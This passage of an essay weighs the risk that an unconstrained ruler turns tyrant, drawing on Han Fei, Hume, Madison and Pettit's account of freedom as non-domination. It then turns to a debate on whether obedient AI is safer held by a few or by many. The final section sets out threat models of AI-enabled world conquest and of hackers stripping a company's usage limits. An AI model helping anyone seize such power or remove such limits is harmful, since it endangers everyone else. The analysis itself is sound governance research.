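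The formula assumes that the rulers are independent, meaning that knowing how one ruler behaved doesn't help predict how the next will. That is unlikely, because a tyrant may choose an heir like himself. If every tyrant did so, the chance of at least one tyrant in five reigns would still be 54 per cent, but every ruler after the first tyrant would be a tyrant too. On average, 1.8 of the five reigns would be tyrannical, compared with 0.7 if the rulers were independent.

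Rulers also share a human nature that nobody fully understands. Suppose secure power is equally likely to corrupt no one (*c* = 0) or one decent ruler in five (*c* = 0.2). A single ruler would still have a 14.5 per cent chance of becoming a tyrant. But among five rulers, either all would be at risk of corruption or none would, so the chance of at least one tyrant would fall slightly, to 49 per cent, while a run of several tyrants would become more likely.

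With advanced medicine, one ruler might reign for as long as five ordinary rulers. Then *n* is 1, but if *c* was 10 per cent for a thirty-year reign, it must be higher for this longer one. Over 150 years he would face that 10 per cent risk five times, so his chance of becoming a tyrant would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁵, or 44 per cent. This is lower than the 54 per cent for five separate rulers, because people would run the risk of a bad starting character only once. But his chance would reach 67 per cent after 300 years and keep rising towards certainty for as long as he lived.

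That calculation assumes that the risk of the ruler turning bad never falls. Herd thinks it would fall, because secure power would improve him. If the risk halved every thirty years, the total chance of tyranny would stay below about 23 per cent however long he reigned. So whether Acton or Herd is right about what power does to people matters enormously for a very long reign, but much less for one of ten years.

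Whether a 14.5 per cent risk is acceptable depends on how bad the tyranny would be and how long it would last. If voters could remove a tyrant after four years, they would suffer four years of tyranny. If he ruled for 200 years, the same 14.5 per cent risk would threaten fifty times as many. Suppose that living under a tyrant would be *L* times as bad as living under a decent unconstrained ruler would be good, compared with having no such ruler. Gambling on the ruler then does more harm than good on average if:

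*L* > 0.855 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 5.9

Many people would think a permanent tyranny much more than six times as bad as a good ruler is good. If *L* is 100, even a 1 per cent chance of tyranny is too high. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything Herd believes about human goodness and still refuse the gamble. But if permanent tyranny is so bad that any chance of it is unacceptable, then any plan with some chance of an equally bad and permanent disaster is unacceptable too, and every plan may carry such a chance.

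### Governing without trusting the ruler

People worked out long ago that a state shouldn't depend on having a good ruler. Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BC, wanted rulers to have absolute authority but had a low opinion of the people who inherited it. *Submerged by Absolute Power* (Pines, 2013) translates his answer to opponents who thought good government had to wait for a worthy ruler. Han Fei wrote that sages and monstrous tyrants each appear about once in a thousand generations, and he was concerned with the average rulers in between. He argued that a state that ignored its laws and waited for a sage would have one orderly generation and a thousand calamitous ones, while a state with good laws would have a thousand orderly generations and a single calamitous one, when the tyrant came.

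Han Fei therefore expected most rulers to be mediocre and easy for their ministers to deceive, not tyrannical. His remedy was to keep all authority in the ruler's hands but persuade him to follow fixed laws and set aside his own likes and dislikes when governing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* quotes the scholar A. C. Graham's remark that such a ruler would do only what "an elementary computer" could do.

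Nobody could force Han Fei's ruler to follow the laws, so Han Fei appealed to the ruler's self-interest. He warned that ministers would exploit any preference the ruler revealed, and promised that the ruler could take the credit for their successes. A ruler with loyal machines would have no scheming ministers to fear, so he could indulge his preferences more safely.

Han Fei was much harsher about ministers. He advised rulers to treat every minister as a would-be murderer who wasn't ready yet. Yet according to Pines, subordinates murdered only six rulers during the Warring States period, the two and a half centuries of conflict in which Han Fei lived. Perhaps watchful rulers had deterred the rest. In any case, Han Fei's advice could be sensible even if very few ministers would have killed anyone.

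The Scottish philosopher David Hume distinguished between assuming the worst about rulers as a precaution and predicting that they will behave that way. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only about his private interest. Without that assumption, he wrote, people would have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which was no security at all. But he thought it strange that "a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact".

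Hume explained the oddity by saying that people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains most people in private life, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps it, and he learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. An assembly also decides by majority, so if most members follow their own interest, the whole body acts as if nobody in it cared about the public. This suggests that a small group in control of an AI might treat outsiders worse than its members would individually. A lone ruler has no party to reassure him, though flatterers might reassure him instead.

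Hume also described a body that could have taken absolute power and hadn't. Only the House of Commons could grant money, so it could have forced the king to give up his powers one by one. Hume thought Cicero and Tacitus would have expected it to do so, because they believed people are never satisfied with the power they have. He argued that the Commons held back because the king had many well-paid offices to give away, and most members had more to gain from those than from destroying the monarchy. He also gave some credit to the honest members. So people don't always take absolute power when they can, but the Commons held back largely because of rewards that an unconstrained ruler wouldn't need from anyone.

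The American founders knew these ideas well, and Alexander Hamilton took the maxim about knaves from Hume's essay. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison explained how to act on such distrust. He saw elections as the main control on a government but wanted "auxiliary precautions" as well. Each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its officials should have a personal motive to do so. An ambitious judge would then defend the courts against an ambitious president, even if neither cared much about the public.

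When Madison asked how to protect a minority from an unjust majority, one method he considered was to give power to a hereditary or self-appointed ruler who didn't depend on the rest of society for support. He called this "a precarious security" at best, because the ruler might side with the majority or turn against everyone. He preferred a large republic with so many different interests and religious sects that they would rarely combine to oppress anyone. He objected that the ruler's conduct would be unpredictable, a much weaker claim than the motive premise.

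A bank can sensibly require two signatures on large payments even if it expects most of its clerks to be honest, because one thief could do great damage and a second signature takes a minute. Han Fei, Hume and Madison give similar reasons to guard against bad rulers, so quoting them as evidence that an unconstrained ruler would be a tyrant misuses them. Their advice is easiest to follow when the precaution does little harm. If requiring a second signature could itself bankrupt the bank, the manager would want to know how many clerks were dishonest before deciding whether to require it.

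### The slave of a kind master

Anyone who thinks unchecked power is itself a wrong can object to an unconstrained ruler without assuming anything about his motives. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the best-known account of why such power is wrong, based on the idea of freedom as non-domination. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he traced this idea to the Romans, who thought that having a master was enough to make a person unfree.

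The main example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone, although the law allows the master to whip him at will. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, this slave has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find this conclusion deeply counterintuitive. Pettit concludes that freedom also requires that nobody be in a position to interfere with you just because they want to. Dahl and Nexø also give the example of a subject whose almighty king leaves him alone.

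Not every power to interfere counts as domination. If a man asks a friend to hide his cigarettes and can change his instructions whenever he likes, the friend interferes with him but doesn't dominate him. Philosophers in this tradition, who call themselves republicans, think that laws can also interfere without dominating if the people who live under them have enough control over them. The subjects of an unconstrained ruler would have no such control. Even if the ruler asked their opinion every day and always followed it, they would still depend on his continuing to do so. To stop dominating them, he would have to give someone the power to stop him, and then he would be constrained.

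Critics have long suspected that this account confuses freedom with something else. William Paley, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, thought that people who defined liberty this way were describing its safeguards rather than liberty itself. On his view, a kind master's slaves may be free for the moment, but nothing guarantees that they will stay free. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* mentions that Pettit had already answered Paley at some length in *Republicanism*.

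Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter developed a more exact objection. They measure a person's freedom by the combinations of actions that other people would let him carry out. A subject may be able to criticise the ruler and able to keep his house, but if the ruler would take the house in response to criticism, the subject isn't free to do both. This is true even if he stays silent and the ruler never does anything to him. Domination therefore usually reduces freedom, because powerful people usually would interfere with some of the things others might do. Carter concludes that the two accounts will in practice give the same judgements about how free people are.

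Kramer and Pettit disagree about cases where the powerful person really wouldn't interfere. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily enslave the people living near him but has no wish to, and who keeps to himself in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant takes away none of their freedom. Pettit thinks people who live at a giant's mercy aren't free, even if they are lucky enough to have a gentle one.

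Pettit argues that if freedom depended on the chance of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master until the master became harmless. That seems wrong, because grovelling is part of what makes slavery degrading. Carter and Kramer can answer that a slave who has to flatter his master has lost every combination of actions that includes speaking frankly, so he has gained less freedom than it seems. This is a good answer if the master needs flattering, but it doesn't help if he would be just as kind to a slave who insulted him. In that case, each side has to accept a conclusion that the other finds absurd.

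If Pettit is right, the constraint-removal argument needs no premise about motives, because even a saintly ruler without constraints would take away his subjects' freedom. If Carter and Kramer are right, the loss of freedom depends on how likely the ruler is to interfere, so the argument again needs estimates such as *p* and *c*. Those estimates would have to cover lesser interference as well as tyranny, because a fairly mild ruler might still punish some kinds of criticism.

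Niko Kolodny raises a different objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023), arguing that many complaints people make in the name of freedom are really complaints about being another person's inferior. On his view, a kind master's slave has good reason to resent his position because the master stands above him, whatever that does to his freedom. Pettit responds in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). He presents the Roman view that slaves lacked freedom "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them", and says that on modern versions of it any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent. This disagreement matters little for a ruler's subjects, since they would be both under his power and beneath him in rank.

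Another difficulty is that almost anyone could be at the mercy of others, even in a well-run democracy, if enough of their neighbours joined together. Republicans reply that the neighbours don't yet have this power, because they would first have to find one another, agree on a plan and evade the police. The distinction is a matter of degree, but an unconstrained ruler clearly has this power, because he needn't persuade anyone before he acts.

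Even someone who accepts all of Pettit's argument may think that a kind ruler's domination is a much smaller evil than famine or war. The slave of a kind master is far better off than the slave of a cruel one. So the argument gives people a reason to avoid an unconstrained ruler, but they still have to decide how much they would risk to do so.

### Compared with what?

Even if people refuse to have one ruler, someone may still have dangerous power. Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether it would be worse for a few people or a great many to own AI that obeys its owners. Both would prefer that nobody built such AI yet, or that it followed human morality instead of its owner's orders, but they expect that people may get neither.

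Herd thinks it would be worse to spread AI widely once it was strong enough to help someone take over the world. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but he compares an AI that can design better AI and new weapons to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. Defenders would have to counter every kind of weapon that anyone's AI might invent, because an attacker would need only one that worked. People willing to strike first would have an advantage, so the struggle would favour the most vicious. Preventing this might require watching everyone all the time, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to prevent.

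Herd also worries about AI that obeys nobody, because the more people race to build powerful systems, the more chances there are for someone to lose control of one. He says that without this danger he would be undecided between spreading AI and concentrating it.

cousin_it replies that threatening the whole world is a moving target, because everyone else's technology improves too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, another person's AI can find a cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons are easier to detect. He expects ordinary people to use their AI mostly for self-reliance and small acts of resistance, and he thinks that spreading power to the people it affects has usually gone well. The danger from overlords seems to him far more certain than the danger from someone in a basement.

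One commenter objected that this relied on defence beating every weapon that technology would ever give a small group. If there were no defence against just one such weapon, everyone would be at the mercy of whoever built it in secret. cousin_it answered that even today only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons. He thought the weapons most likely to be built in a basement were ones that copy themselves, such as germs and computer worms, and that the world was getting better at stopping those. But he admitted he couldn't rule out a machine that let one person hold the world to ransom.

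The same kind of arithmetic applies to many owners of such AI as to a series of rulers. Suppose a billion people own it and one in a million of them would try to destroy or conquer the world, which makes 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past everyone else's defences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, which is less than the 14.5 per cent for one ruler in the earlier example. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Herd and cousin_it could therefore agree about human nature and still disagree about which option is safer, because one expects the defences to fail and the other expects them to hold.

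It is doubtful that these attempts would be independent either, since a thousand people might all try the same few weapons. Either the defences against those weapons work and nearly all the attempts fail, or they don't and an early attempt succeeds. Successful attackers might also kill everyone, which would be as irreversible as an unconstrained ruler's power, so the permanence of a disaster is a reason to fear both options.

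The number of people who control AI could also fall somewhere between one and a billion. Herd thinks a small group that cooperated would be safer than one person, because a truly horrible member would be less likely to get full control, and he would like a democratic process to direct the group. Another commenter favoured something closer to the present system, in which companies let most people use AI but block uses such as building nuclear weapons. The commenter wanted the public to have more say over those limits. Someone would still have to stop the company, a head of state or hackers from taking control of the AI and removing the limits.
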